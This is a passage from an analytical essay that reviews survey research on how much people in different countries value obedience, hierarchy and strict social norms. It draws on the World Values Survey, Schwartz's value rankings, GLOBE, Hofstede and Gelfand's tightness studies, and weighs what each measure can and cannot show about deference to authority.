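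*What does democracy mean* (Exploring the Problem Space, 2022) describes a survey in which respondents rated how essential it is to democracy that people obey their rulers, from 1 (not at all essential) to 10 (definitely essential). About 80% of respondents in Libya chose 5 or more, compared with about 70% in Cyprus and 67% in Ukraine. A rating of 1 was much more common in Slovakia (19%) and Uruguay (18%) than in Libya (5%).

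A high rating can mean at least two things. Welzel and Kirsch (2017) argue in *Democracy Misunderstood* that many people around the world who support democracy have an authoritarian idea of what it is. Such a person may think that in a good democracy, citizens do as the government tells them. Someone else may give a 10 because elections are pointless if the losers ignore the winners' laws, and she would stop deferring to the rulers if they canceled the next election. Respondents are also rating what is essential to democracy, not what they want, so a man could give a high rating and count obedience against democracy. In Libya, 6% of people volunteered that obeying rulers goes against democracy.

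### Change over time

In the United Kingdom, the share of people who chose obedience for children fell from 42% in 1990 to 12% in 2022. In the United States, it fell from 39% in 1990 to 21% in 2017. In Australia, it was 39% in 2005 and 19% in 2018, although Australians had only ten qualities to choose from in 2005.

The share of people in Great Britain who chose obedience rose to 50% in 1998, then fell to 11% by 2022. These figures leave out Northern Ireland. Bobby Duffy, who led the British part of the survey, suggests in King's College London's *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness* (2023) that people have come to value self-expression more in general, while still wanting children to behave well. About as many Britons chose good manners in 2022 as in 1990, which supports his second point.

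Elsewhere, obedience has held steady or even become more popular. The table compares the last two waves in ten countries.

| Country | 2010–14 | 2017–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 42% | 56% |
| Spain | 31% | 41% |
| Morocco | 29% | 36% |
| Mexico | 55% | 57% |
| Turkey | 34% | 34% |
| Nigeria | 63% | 58% |
| Philippines | 41% | 33% |
| United States | 28% | 21% |
| Poland | 34% | 21% |
| Russia | 35% | 19% |

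Good manners returned to the list in the later wave, which should have lowered the share of people choosing obedience everywhere. Some of the falls may therefore be smaller than they look, while the rises in Spain and Morocco occurred despite the change. The Egyptian rise is less certain, because the later interviewers let some people choose more than five qualities. The Mexican rise is small enough to be chance. In Turkey, about 10% of respondents gave no usable answer in 2018, and 38% of the rest chose obedience, so there may have been a slight rise there too.

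### Inglehart's theory of value change

The best-known explanation for such changes comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who led the World Values Survey for many years. He argued that people care most about what they lack. People who worry about food or violence want order and a strong group, while those who take safety for granted can care more about making their own choices. Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy's long-term, but fragile appeal* similarly describes self-expression growing more important once people have met their basic needs. Inglehart also argued that people form their basic values when they are young and mostly keep them. A country that grows rich should therefore change slowly, as people who grew up in safety replace those who didn't.

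Inglehart later described a related move from traditional to modern values. Corneo and Neher (2012), in *Income Inequality and Self-Reported Values*, cite his work with Wayne Baker, which found this move in developed countries after the Second World War. Inglehart and Baker measured it partly with two of the survey's questions. They counted people as more traditional if they wanted more respect for authority, or if they preferred obedience and religious faith in children to independence and determination. Because the measure includes support for obedience, a fall in that support is not independent evidence of modernization.

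The British figures only partly fit the theory. In 1999, 56% of people born before 1945 chose obedience, compared with 46% of those born between 1945 and 1965, a gap the theory predicts. But by 2022 the two figures had fallen to 24% and 13%. Most of this fall came from people changing their answers as they got older, rather than from younger people replacing them. Inglehart accepted that events such as a recession could shift every generation at once, but he expected such shifts to be mostly temporary. This one has lasted two decades.

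Wealth is also a poor predictor of differences between countries. China was much poorer than Spain in 2018, yet Spaniards were about seven times as likely to choose obedience. Inglehart and Baker offered a partial explanation for such cases, arguing that a country's religious and political history keeps shaping its values long after it grows rich. Communist governments in China, for example, spent decades attacking traditional authority. But using history to explain these differences leaves less for security to explain.

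Another political scientist, Scott Flanagan, objected in the 1980s that Inglehart had combined two changes. One is a move away from caring mainly about money and safety. The other is a move from deferring to authority toward thinking for oneself. Flanagan thought the second had its own causes, including education. The Gallup poll fits his view. In all eight countries, people with less schooling were more likely to choose obedience, and in five of them the gap was more than 20 percentage points. But educated people also tend to be richer and safer, so the poll can't separate his explanation from Inglehart's.

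Corneo and Neher found no robust effect of inequality on how much people value obedience, using answers from about 190,000 people in 34 mostly rich countries over almost 30 years. This is only weak evidence against Inglehart. Inequality might make people value obedience by leaving some of them less secure, but a country can also become more unequal while its poorest people become safer.

In a more basic criticism, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods argued in 2016 that Inglehart's value scales lack measurement invariance across most of the world, meaning that the same answers may not reflect the same values in different countries. Christian Welzel and Inglehart replied that the national averages still predict what they should, such as how democratic a country is. That may be enough for studying democracy, but it doesn't help much with counting people who defer, because a national average can predict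 a country's institutions well without showing what any one person meant by choosing obedience.

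## Where do obedience and hierarchy rank among the things people value?

Anyone who combines people's values needs to know how much each person cares about obedience compared with their other values. A rating of obedience alone can't show this. Suppose Rosa and Tomás both rate obedience 5 out of 7. Rosa rates kindness, freedom and safety 7, while Tomás rates everything else 3 or lower. If their priest told them to turn away a hungry neighbor, Rosa would probably feed the neighbor and Tomás probably wouldn't.

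The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed the most widely used surveys of how people rank their values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) argues that people act on trade-offs between values. For example, going to church may serve tradition and security at the expense of pleasure and independence, so whether a person goes depends on which matter more to her. He criticizes surveys that ask only whether people agree with or approve of something, because different values could lead people to the same answer. The World Values Survey's question about greater respect for authority has this weakness.

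### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz defines values as goals that matter to a person across many situations and guide her life. He distinguishes ten: self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure), achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (caring for people close to oneself) and universalism (caring for everyone and for nature).

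He arranges them in a circle, in that order, with universalism next to self-direction. The same action can usually serve neighboring values, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Conformity and tradition share a slice of the circle because both involve putting other people's expectations before one's own wishes. Self-direction and stimulation are on the opposite side. A nun who follows her abbess's instructions and her order's customs serves conformity and tradition at once, but she can't easily satisfy a taste for novelty the same way.

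Studies in 67 nations support this structure. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the same circular pattern among 9,590 people in China.

### Where obedience appears

Schwartz's original survey lists words and phrases, each with a short explanation, and people rate how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. Four of the ten values include something related to authority or order.

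| Value | Items that measure it |
|---|---|
| Conformity | Politeness, obedient, self-discipline, honoring parents and elders |
| Tradition | Humble, accepting my portion in life, devout, respect for tradition, moderate |
| Security | Family security, national security, social order, clean, reciprocation of favors |
| Power | Social power, authority, wealth, preserving my public image |

"Obedient" is only one of four conformity items, and the survey defines it as being dutiful and meeting obligations. Someone could rate it highly because they value paying their rent on time, without thinking of a boss or priest. "Authority" is a power item because it refers to having authority over others, so someone who rates it highly wants to give orders rather than follow them.

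In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines conformity as submitting to people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers or bosses, whose demands may change, and tradition as submitting to customs and ideas from the past. Maria's deference to her priest is therefore closer to conformity, while the man who wants to do whatever his book says might fall under tradition, as devout.

Schwartz also writes that conformity leads people to cooperate "in order to avoid negative outcomes for self". If an employee follows orders because she fears losing her job, her deference is derived from that fear, and she would stop obeying if the danger passed. So even a very high conformity score doesn't show that someone wants to obey regardless of the order.

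### Why researchers center the scores

Some people give high ratings to everything. To correct for this, researchers subtract each person's average rating across all the items from their score for each value. If Rosa and Tomás both score 5 on conformity, but her average is 6 and his is 3, their centered scores are −1 and +2. GESIS recommends centered scores for comparing priorities, because attitudes and behavior depend on the relative importance of competing values.

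Borg and Bardi point out that a person's average rating can be meaningful, so centering may throw information away. Rosa, for example, may care more than Tomás about almost everything. An aggregate that gives everyone the same 100 points to spend would use little of that information. But if stronger feelings count for more, as in Yudkowsky's scheme, losing it could affect the outcome.

### A ranking that most nations share

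Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared value rankings from 63 nations. They had representative or nearly representative samples of adults in 13 nations, or in regions within them, along with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 college students in 54. People rated each item from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi then shifted each sample's ratings to center on 4.

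| Value | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
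| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Conformity comes fifth among adults and teachers and sixth among students. Tradition comes eighth or ninth, and power comes last in all three groups.

Conformity looks less important in the rankings than in the ratings. Adults rate it only 0.23 points below self-direction, while they rate tradition more than 1.5 points below. But the conformity score combines obedience with politeness and self-discipline, so it doesn't show how people rate obedience alone. If they rate it about the same as the other items, most people value obedience almost as much as their independence, but they may rate it much lower.

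Most nations rank the values similarly. When Schwartz and Bardi correlated each of the 13 adult samples with the average of the others, the typical correlation was .92, and the lowest, in Chile, was .80. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, also found more consensus than disagreement across countries. Their data included World Values Survey answers from almost 85,000 people in 62 countries.

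A high correlation still leaves room for differences over obedience. Schoolteachers in Singapore rated conformity (4.56) above self-direction (3.97), the reverse of the usual order, but they rated security and benevolence higher than either. Schwartz and Bardi recommend comparing such scores with the international average, and by that comparison Singapore's teachers look unusually conservative. For an aggregate, however, it is more useful to compare the ratings one person gives to different values. A Singaporean teacher may care more about conformity than a French teacher does and still put her family's safety first.

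### Where conformity comes first

In every black African sample, from Ghana, Namibia, Nigeria, Uganda and Zimbabwe, the average person rated conformity above all other values and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Similarly, in the World Values Survey, most people in Nigeria, Ghana and Zimbabwe chose obedience as an important quality for children, but only about a third of people in the Philippines did.

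Schwartz and Bardi offer household size as a plausible but untested explanation for the African pattern. These people grew up in households that averaged more than ten members, often from several generations, with little privacy. Living that closely requires many rules, and a child who insists on doing things her own way causes trouble for the rest of the household.

Measurement problems may account for part of the difference. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers didn't clearly separate all ten values. But the same ranking appeared in African samples without this problem, so the ranking is unlikely to be just noise.

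These exceptions matter more in an aggregate that counts people equally than in an average of nations. Schwartz and Bardi gave every nation equal weight, so Nigeria counted as much as Estonia, which has far fewer people. They got the same order when they weighted eight world regions equally, but they didn't weight nations by population.

### Do teachers and students represent everyone else?

Teachers and students have more schooling than most people, and people with less schooling are more likely to value obedience in children. Schwartz and Bardi reply that the teachers' average ratings correlate at .98 with those of the 13 adult samples, and the students' at .97.

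This is a good answer for the countries the 13 adult samples cover. But the only African sample is of employed white people in one South African town, the Chinese sample is of factory workers in Shanghai, and there is no Indian sample. So Schwartz and Bardi couldn't check whether farmers in Uganda or India rank values the way teachers there do. The survey also asks people to rate abstract words on a complicated scale, which works badly with people who have had little schooling.

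The ranking could also depend on which items the researchers chose. To test this, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split each value's items in half twenty times and compared the rankings from the two halves. The rank correlation averaged .84, so the overall order doesn't depend much on particular items. This supports the ranking of conformity as a whole, but it doesn't show where obedience alone would rank.

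People might also give answers that they think sound good. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies from many countries in which value ratings predicted behavior, including voting, religious observance and purchases. In Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves favorably were no more likely than others to call values important. These findings make it less likely that the rankings mostly reflect a wish to look good.

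### Newer surveys

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) used a newer questionnaire that divides the circle into 19 narrower values. People read short descriptions of someone and say how similar that person is to them, instead of rating abstract words. Between 2017 and 2020, 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups took part.

The questionnaire splits conformity into two parts. Not upsetting other people ranked 14th of the 19 values, and complying with rules, laws and formal obligations ranked 16th. Tradition ranked 17th, ahead of only the two kinds of power. In at least three quarters of the groups, complying with rules scored below people's average across all the values. The freedom to decide one's own actions ranked third.

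Conformity ranks lower here than in the 2001 results, where adults and teachers rated it above achievement and hedonism. The older conformity score included self-discipline, which people may value for reasons unrelated to obedience. Many of the newer samples are also young adults, and most are made up of people who were easy to recruit. The questionnaire passes the test for comparing the order of values across most groups, but it fails the stricter test for comparing average scores. Its results can therefore show that rule-following ranks low in most places, but not that Ghanaians care about it more than Swedes.

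The European Social Survey uses random samples and has a question closer to obedience. It describes someone who "believes that people should do what they're told" and follows rules even when nobody is watching. A note to translators explains that the person giving the instruction has some authority. GESIS reports average ratings from 54,673 people in 29 mostly European countries in 2012. A rating of 6 means "very much like me".

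| Description (shortened) | All countries | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to help the people around them | 4.84 | 5.03 |
| Wants to make their own decisions | 4.83 | 5.12 |
| Wants to live in secure surroundings | 4.77 | 4.58 |
| Wants to have a good time | 4.06 | 4.61 |
| Thinks people should do what they're told | 3.94 | 3.49 |
| Wants to be rich | 3.10 | 2.70 |

On average, Europeans said that a person who believes in doing what they're told was "somewhat" like them. They identified much more with someone who makes their own decisions. Their answers varied more for obedience, with a standard deviation of 1.39 compared with 1.09 for making one's own decisions, so a sizable group said the obedient person was a lot like them despite the low average.

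Some of that group may be thinking of rules rather than orders. A driver who stops at red lights on an empty road might say the description fits her, even though she would argue with a police officer who gave her a silly instruction.

### Hierarchy in whole societies

Schwartz also compared whole societies by looking at which values tend to have high average ratings in the same places. The data for these comparisons came from 67,145 people in 68 countries between 1988 and 2002, according to *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill*, a study of coronavirus deaths.

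One of his dimensions runs from autonomy to embeddedness. In an embedded society, people find meaning mainly through their place in a group, and the culture values order, tradition and obedience. Another runs from egalitarianism to hierarchy. A hierarchical culture treats unequal power and fixed roles as legitimate. Because obedience belongs with embeddedness, a society's hierarchy score is at best an indirect measure of how much it values obedience. Villagers might expect sons to obey their fathers but resent anyone who tries to rule over other families.

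The social psychologist Geert Hofstede had earlier compared countries on power distance, the extent to which people with less power expect and accept that power is unequal. He used surveys of IBM employees, first from 40 national or regional subsidiaries and later from 53. Because they all worked for the same company, differences between Swedish and Mexican employees, for example, couldn't come from having different employers. But IBM's staff were not typical of their countries.

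Hofstede's index is also a poor measure of how much people want hierarchy. It combines how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers, how they thought their boss made decisions, and what kind of boss they would prefer. Only the last concerns what they want, so a country could score high because its workers were afraid of bosses they disliked. Schwartz adds that the index deals mostly with work and distinguishes between national cultures, not individuals, so it can't show which people in a country value obedience.

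### How unequal power is, and how unequal it should be

The GLOBE project, an international study of culture and leadership, asked more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures to describe their society as it was and, separately, as they thought it should be. For example, they said whether followers were expected to obey their leaders without question, and whether followers should be. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cross-Cultural Lessons in Leadership*, the managers worked in industries such as food and banking and answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

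The average score for power distance was about 5.2 for society as it was and about 2.8 for society as it should be. On average, these managers thought power was very unequal and wanted it to be much less so.

People can therefore live under a hierarchy without wanting one. A clerk might carry out every instruction from her boss but much prefer that he ask for her opinion. Someone who inferred her values from her behavior might wrongly conclude that she wants to obey him. An aggregate based on how people behave in hierarchical societies could contain the same error for millions of people.

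Hofstede objected to treating the "should be" answers as people's values, because what people consider desirable for everyone can differ from what they desire for themselves. A manager can sincerely say that power should be more equal while enjoying his own office and wanting his staff to do as he says. GLOBE's researchers replied that they meant to ask about society, and that nobody should assume a society's practices can be inferred from its members' personal values, or the reverse. The "should be" answers may still matter for extrapolated preferences, because what the manager thinks desirable may be part of the person he wishes he were.

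"Should be" answers may also depend on current conditions. In societies where managers saw more inequality of power, they tended to want less of it. Some may have been asking for less inequality than they had, rather than describing an ideal level. But the average "should be" score is well below the scale's midpoint of 4, which suggests that most of the managers wanted fairly equal power, not just slightly less inequality. *The Differentiating Characteristics of Societal Cultures* (Baniasadi and Dastmalchian, 2014) uses GLOBE's published scores to examine this difference between practices and values as part of a study of societies' potential for change.

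Middle managers' answers aren't enough to establish what farmers or factory workers want. Giving orders might make managers like hierarchy more than their staff do, but they also take orders, and many have enough education and experience to think they could do their boss's job, which might make them like it less.

GLOBE's questions were also about leaders and followers in society, not authorities that people choose for themselves. A manager in Manila could do whatever his priest tells him and still want workers to challenge their bosses.

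## Do strict social norms mean that people value obedience?

Tightness is how strong a society's norms are and how little deviation from them it tolerates. In a tight society, people agree on how to behave on a bus or at a funeral, and others soon rebuke anyone who behaves differently. In a loose society, people let more behavior pass without comment.

People who live by many strict rules may not value obedience. They may live with stricter norms than they want, just as GLOBE's managers lived with far more hierarchy than they wanted. Tightness scores may therefore not help to estimate how many people defer to authority.

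### How tight are different nations?

Gelfand (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, compared 33 nations with the help of more than 40 co-authors. Between 2000 and 2003, they surveyed 6,823 people, about 200 in each nation and roughly half of them students. Each person rated six statements about their country, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

- It has many social norms that people are supposed to follow.
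- It has very clear expectations about how to act in most situations.
- People agree on which behavior is appropriate.
- People have a lot of freedom to decide how to behave (this counts against tightness).
- Others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately.
- People almost always comply with social norms.

The researchers subtracted each person's average across the whole survey from their ratings, then multiplied the result by ten. Pakistan had the highest score, 12.3, so Pakistanis rated the six statements about 1.2 points above their usual answer. Malaysia (11.8) and India (11.0) came next. South Korea (10.0), Norway (9.5) and Japan (8.6) were also well above the average of 6.5, while the United States scored 5.1. Ukraine was the loosest nation, at 1.6.

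The same people also rated how appropriate 12 kinds of behavior would be in 15 everyday situations, such as cursing in a library or eating in a bank. A situation is constrained if few of the 12 behaviors are considered appropriate there. Situations were more constrained in tighter nations, with a correlation of .55.

The method could have produced some of that correlation. Most of the survey consisted of these ratings, so people who found little behavior acceptable had a low average, and subtracting a low average leaves a higher tightness score. But Gelfand reports that the results hardly changed without the adjustment.

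Tight nations were also more likely to have autocratic rule (.47) and the death penalty (.60), and their citizens were less likely to sign petitions or join demonstrations (−.40). These correlations control for national income, which was almost unrelated to tightness.

People in tight nations were more likely to say that a government's main responsibility is to keep order (.61). They also looked more favorably on army rule and on strong leaders who ignore parliament and elections (.38). These findings suggest some connection between strict norms and approval of authority, though wanting a strong leader may be only derived deference.

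A more direct comparison gives less support for a connection. Inglehart's scale of traditional versus secular values, which includes support for obedience, correlated with tightness at only −.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Do threats make norms stricter?

Gelfand argues that societies develop strict norms when they face threats such as war, disease, natural disasters or food shortages. Imagine a village that depends on a dike to hold back a river, where each family maintains its own stretch. If one family neglects its part, everyone's fields flood, so the neighbors watch one another closely and punish carelessness. People in a village on high ground don't face this risk, so they have less reason to police each other.

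The data mostly fit this theory. Tighter nations tended to have denser populations in the year 1500 (r = .77), more food deprivation (r = .52), more natural disasters (r = .47) and more territorial threats from neighboring countries between 1918 and 2001 (r = .41). Infectious diseases also tended to have been more common in their past (r = .36). Population density in 1500 is especially useful evidence because modern norms can't have caused it.

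These are still correlations across a few dozen nations, many of which share borders and history. Gelfand's team also expected threats and strict norms to influence each other. For example, strict norms might change how people farm or where they settle, and so alter the threats they face.

*Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, cites research finding that looser societies had less success in limiting cases and deaths early on. This suggests that strict norms help people cope with a threat, but not that threats produce strict norms.

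In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people which threats their society faced. In countries where people named more threats, they hardly approved more of physically confronting someone who broke a norm (.12). A country's history of infectious disease predicted this approval better (.47). So if threats do make people stricter, past danger may matter more than how threatened people feel today.

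Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't imply that people in threatened societies want to obey anyone. The villagers may appoint a dike master and do what he says, but they can also enforce the rule among themselves. Some may maintain the dike because they fear a flood, and others because their parents did.

### Why the scale doesn't measure deference

People respond to the six statements by describing their country, not what they want. A Pakistani student who hates the rules around her would get a high tightness score if she truthfully agreed that they are numerous, clear and strictly enforced. A Ukrainian who longs for order would get a low score for accurately reporting that his country has little of it.

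Evidence from Estonia supports this reading. *Across-Time Change and Variation in Cultural Tightness-Looseness* (Mandel and Realo, 2015) analyzed nationally representative surveys from 2002 and 2012. In 2002, tightness ratings on the original scale from 1 to 6 averaged 3.86 among people who answered in Estonian and 3.87 among those who answered in Russian. In 2012, the averages were 4.02 and 4.01. Earlier research had found considerable differences between the two groups' values, so a measure of personal values would probably have shown a gap between them. Their almost identical answers make sense if both groups were describing the same country.

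Norms also differ from commands. If Maria's priest moved the weekly fast from Friday to Wednesday, she would fast on Wednesday, because what she ought to do depends on what he says. But nobody can make singing in a library acceptable just by announcing that it is. People stay quiet there because others expect it, and they may not be following any authority.

Strict norms can exist where people reject hierarchy. The supplement to Gelfand's study gives the example of Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that were traditionally highly egalitarian. A norm can also require disobedience. If everyone in a neighborhood shuns people who cooperate with the police, the norm against cooperating is strict, and following it means defying an authority.

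The study also found that people in nations with more constrained situations were more likely to describe themselves as cautious and dutiful, for instance by agreeing that they stick to the rules. This suggests that many people adopt the standards around them instead of just putting up with them. But a woman who sticks to her community's rules may still refuse an unusual order from its leader, perhaps because the order breaks those rules.

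### Comparing tightness with obedience in children

If strict norms reflected a high regard for obedience, people in tight nations would be more likely to choose obedience as an important quality for children. King's College London's report gives obedience figures from 2017–22 for fifteen nations that also have a tightness score. The table lists them from tightest to loosest. Germany's tightness score is the average of the scores for the former East (7.5) and West (6.5), which were sampled separately.

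| Nation | Tightness | Chose obedience |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10.0 | 5% |
| Norway | 9.5 | 17% |
| Japan | 8.6 | 3% |
| China | 7.9 | 6% |
| Mexico | 7.2 | 57% |
| Germany | 7.0 | 12% |
| United Kingdom | 6.9 | 12% |
| Italy | 6.8 | 23% |
| France | 6.3 | 26% |
| Poland | 6.0 | 21% |
| Spain | 5.4 | 41% |
| United States | 5.1 | 21% |
| Australia | 4.4 | 19% |
| Greece | 3.9 | 26% |
| Brazil | 3.5 | 43% |

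People in the tighter nations were less likely to choose obedience (correlation −.51). In Norway, 85% of people chose independence, the highest share among the report's 24 countries. Norwegians may have a strict norm that children should learn to think for themselves.

A few countries have a large influence on this result. South Korea and Japan are tight, but hardly anyone there chose obedience, and without them the correlation weakens to −.33. Leaving out China as well weakens it to −.24. Brazil is loose and obedience is popular there, so removing only Brazil gives −.41. Mexico is tighter than average but has strong support for obedience, so removing only Mexico strengthens the correlation to −.74. With so few nations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.81 to 0.

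The three tightest nations, Pakistan, Malaysia and India, are also missing from the comparison. Adding the older World Values Survey figures for Pakistan and India, where about half of people chose obedience, changes the correlation from −.51 to .09, so the negative relationship is not dependable. There is no sign of a strong positive relationship either, although 17 nations are too few to rule out a moderate one.

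The two sets of surveys are also 14 to 22 years apart. That gap may matter more for obedience than for tightness, since support for obedience fell sharply in Britain over that period, while Mandel and Realo found only a small rise in Estonia's tightness over ten years. The tightness scores also come largely from students and other city residents, while the obedience figures come from national samples.

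Like Hofstede's index, these national figures can't show whether the people who see the strictest norms around them are the ones who value obedience.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Later research on everyday norms gives more support for a link with authority. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 kinds of behavior in 10 situations. They also asked about nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. They used the answers to measure how far people put protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Swedes did so most and Ethiopians least.

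Societies that gave more priority to loyalty, authority and purity had stricter everyday norms overall. This is better evidence than a correlation with the government's behavior, because the dilemmas measure what people themselves think is right. But the score combines authority with loyalty and purity, so a society could get the same score by caring mainly about family loyalty or sexual modesty. Eriksson and colleagues also didn't study situations that involve a hierarchy, such as talking back to a boss.

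Strictness also depended on the kind of behavior. Societies that put individuals first had more permissive norms in general, but relative to that baseline they were more tolerant of vulgar behavior and less tolerant of inconsiderate behavior. Laughing in a library, for example, bothers people mainly because it disturbs others. Someone who insists on quiet there is protecting the other readers, so her strictness is weak evidence of whether she would obey the librarian in anything else.

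Norms differed much more between situations than between societies. People in strict and permissive societies frowned on mostly the same things. Norms had also changed little since Gelfand's team collected its ratings. In the 22 societies that Eriksson and colleagues compared, norms had become slightly more permissive overall. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, while flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in most.

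A 2021 study by Eriksson and colleagues reused the six-item tightness scale to examine how people think others should respond when someone breaks a norm. People in tighter countries were more likely to approve of physical confrontation (.50) and of avoiding an offender (.37), but no more likely to approve of an angry remark (−.05). The study measured approval of physical confrontation with two scenarios, one in which someone confronts a person who is using up a shared resource and one in which a man is aggressive toward someone who insulted his mother.

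None of these responses requires an official. The man defending his mother acts on his own, and people who approve of what he does aren't deferring to him. For the minor violations used in this comparison, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral, doing nothing was also the most widely approved response in 31 of the 57 countries.

### Problems with the tightness scale

Realo, one of Gelfand's co-authors in 2011, later found with Mandel that the scale worked poorly in Estonia. The problem was the statement that people have a lot of freedom to decide how to behave. Estonians who agreed with it should have been less likely to agree that their country has many clear norms, but they were slightly more likely to. This also happened among highly educated people, so misunderstanding the statement probably wasn't the only cause.

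As a result, the six ratings weren't very consistent with one another. Their reliability, which measures this consistency, was .47 in 2002 and .51 in 2012, while researchers usually want at least .70. Dropping the statement about freedom raised it to .61 and .71. That statement was also by far the weakest of the six in Gelfand's study.

Of the six statements, the one about freedom comes closest to measuring whether people feel pressured. The Estonian results suggest that people can see many norms around them without feeling restricted, so a high score may not mean that people feel pressured. A driver, for instance, may be glad that everyone keeps to the same side of the road and never think of it as a loss of freedom. But Estonia is one of the loosest nations in the study, and Pakistanis may experience their norms differently.

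The Estonian surveys are also some evidence that the makeup of the original samples didn't skew the ratings. The 188 Estonians in Gelfand's study were 87% women and about half students, yet their average rating before adjustment was the same as that of the 1,582 people in the representative 2002 survey. Mandel and Realo checked only one country, though, so students in Hyderabad might still describe Pakistan differently than its farmers would.

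### Where pressure might distort the answers

Tightness may be more useful as a reason to doubt survey answers than as a measure of deference. In a tight society, someone who disagrees with a widely held value has more to lose by saying so. When a Pakistani father tells an interviewer that children should learn obedience, he may believe it or may be giving the answer his neighbors would expect.

One of Gelfand's findings suggests that strict norms can change behavior without changing the underlying preference. Fewer people in tight nations reported writing with their left hand (−.61). It is unlikely that far fewer people there are born left-handed, so some probably learned to write with their right hand because parents or teachers insisted. Counting only how people write would underestimate how many would have preferred the left. The significance level implies that the correlation is based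 on only about 11 nations, so it is more useful as an illustration than as proof.

Social pressure can hide deference as well as exaggerate it. Most Japanese people oppose more respect for authority, so a Japanese man who wants more of it might not say so. A high tightness score is therefore a reason to allow for more error in both directions when estimating how many people in a country are deferential, rather than to lower the estimate by a fixed amount. The allowance should be especially large where people answered an interviewer face to face.

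Strict norms can also shape what people sincerely want. A woman whose parents punished every act of disobedience may now value obedience as deeply as anyone, and she would then give the same answer in a private survey as in a public one. We can't tell from her country's tightness score whether she would value obedience if she had been raised more gently. Whether a value formed under pressure should count for less is a separate question.

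The warning is also hard to apply to Nigeria and Egypt, where it might matter most. More than half of people there chose obedience for their children, but neither country was among the 33 nations Gelfand studied.

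## Do people think an order they disagree with should still be followed?

A parent can want obedient children without having decided what to do about an instruction they think is mistaken. World Values Survey interviewers asked people about such instructions at work until the survey dropped the question after its fifth wave. The interviewers explained that some people say one should follow a superior's instructions "even when one does not fully agree with them", while others say one should follow them only when convinced that they are right. They then asked which opinion the person shared.

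### Instructions at work

Of the 152,387 answers in the pooled World Values Survey data for 1981–2008, 35.4% were in favor of following the instructions, 42.2% were in favor of being convinced first, and 22.4% were "it depends."

Suppose Anna and Maria work in a bakery, and their manager tells them to bake the rye bread before the white. Both think this is a mistake. Anna does it because the manager is usually right about baking, and Maria does it because he is the manager. Both would choose "follow instructions". Someone who has to be convinced of each instruction doesn't defer to the manager even for Anna's reason. A colleague who would bake the rye first but wouldn't sell moldy bread if told to might say that it depends.

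These answers therefore give rough ceilings for deference at work. If everyone who said "it depends" had limits in mind, at most about 35% of respondents have unlimited deference to their bosses, and at most about 58% have any deference. The true shares of people like Maria are probably much lower. Many people follow instructions because they agreed to when they took the job, because they fear losing it, or because a bakery can't run if everyone debates the order of the loaves. The disagreement in the question is also mild, since a person can "not fully agree" with an instruction she considers harmless and slightly silly.

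The upper limits apply only to obeying bosses. Someone who argues with every manager may still do whatever their holy book says.

The pooled figures are also not weighted by population, so India counts for little more than a small European country. Nearly all the answers date from before 2005.

### Differences between countries

The table gives results for six countries where people were asked the question in the same wording, except that the South African figures pool several surveys. The last column leaves out people who said it depends.

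| Country and year | Follow | Convinced first | Depends | Follow, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2001 | 50.7% | 42.8% | 6.6% | 54% |
| India, 2001 | 43.9% | 38.6% | 17.5% | 53% |
| South Africa, pooled | 43.3% | 39.4% | 17.3% | 52% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2003 | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.3% | 51% |
| Indonesia, 2001 | 26.2% | 50.7% | 23.2% | 34% |
| Czech Republic, 1991 | 17.2% | 50.6% | 32.1% | 25% |

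Egyptians and Saudis are almost level in the last column, though Egyptians look much more deferential in the earlier ones. Most of that gap comes from a difference in how many people avoided choosing. Interviewers may have accepted "it depends" more readily in some countries than in others.

In the World Values Survey, the share of people who favored following instructions they disagree with rose from 34% in the third wave (1995 to 1998) to 40% in the fourth (1999 to 2004). But the share who answered "depends" fell from 25% to 14%, and among people who chose a side, the share in favor of following rose only from 45% to 47%. The two waves also covered different countries, so there is little sign of a real change.

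Indonesia and the Czech Republic differ from the other countries. The Czechs answered soon after communist rule ended, and some may have been thinking of managers the party had appointed. In India, 354 of the 2,002 people interviewed said they didn't know. Including them in the total would lower the share who favor following instructions from 44% to 36%.

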